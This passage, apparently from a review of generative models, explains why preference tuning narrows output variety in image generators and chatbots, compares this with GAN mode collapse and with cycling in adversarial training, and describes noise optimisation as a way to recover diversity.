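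A user can also recover some variety without retraining the model. Many diffusion samplers are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so getting different images from the same prompt requires different noise. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimises the starting noise for a set of images so that they differ from each other but still match the prompt. On the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, this produced substantially more variety than drawing the noise independently.

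### What language models share with image generators

Preference-tuned image generators and chatbots collapse for several of the same reasons. Reward models for images consistently score glossy pictures higher, and those for chatbots do the same for typical text. Both usually score each output separately, without accounting for repetition across outputs. Training then magnifies small differences in reward, and the target distribution can be narrow even with a KL penalty.

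The ideal solution for a GAN has all the variety of the data. Collapse means training has failed to reach that solution, so a better discriminator or more stable updates should help. In preference tuning, the target may be narrow, so optimising more effectively can make collapse worse. Comparing several outputs at once helps in both settings, but a GAN's discriminator is also trained on real images, from which it can learn how much variety is normal. A diversity bonus in preference tuning has no such reference unless a developer supplies one.

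Adversarial training can cause a model to cycle between modes, whatever kind of output it produces. Cycling could therefore also affect the contest that Juneja and colleagues set up between a generator of mathematical errors and a checker. If the checker learned to catch the generator's most common kind of error, the generator could switch to another single kind instead of learning to produce many.
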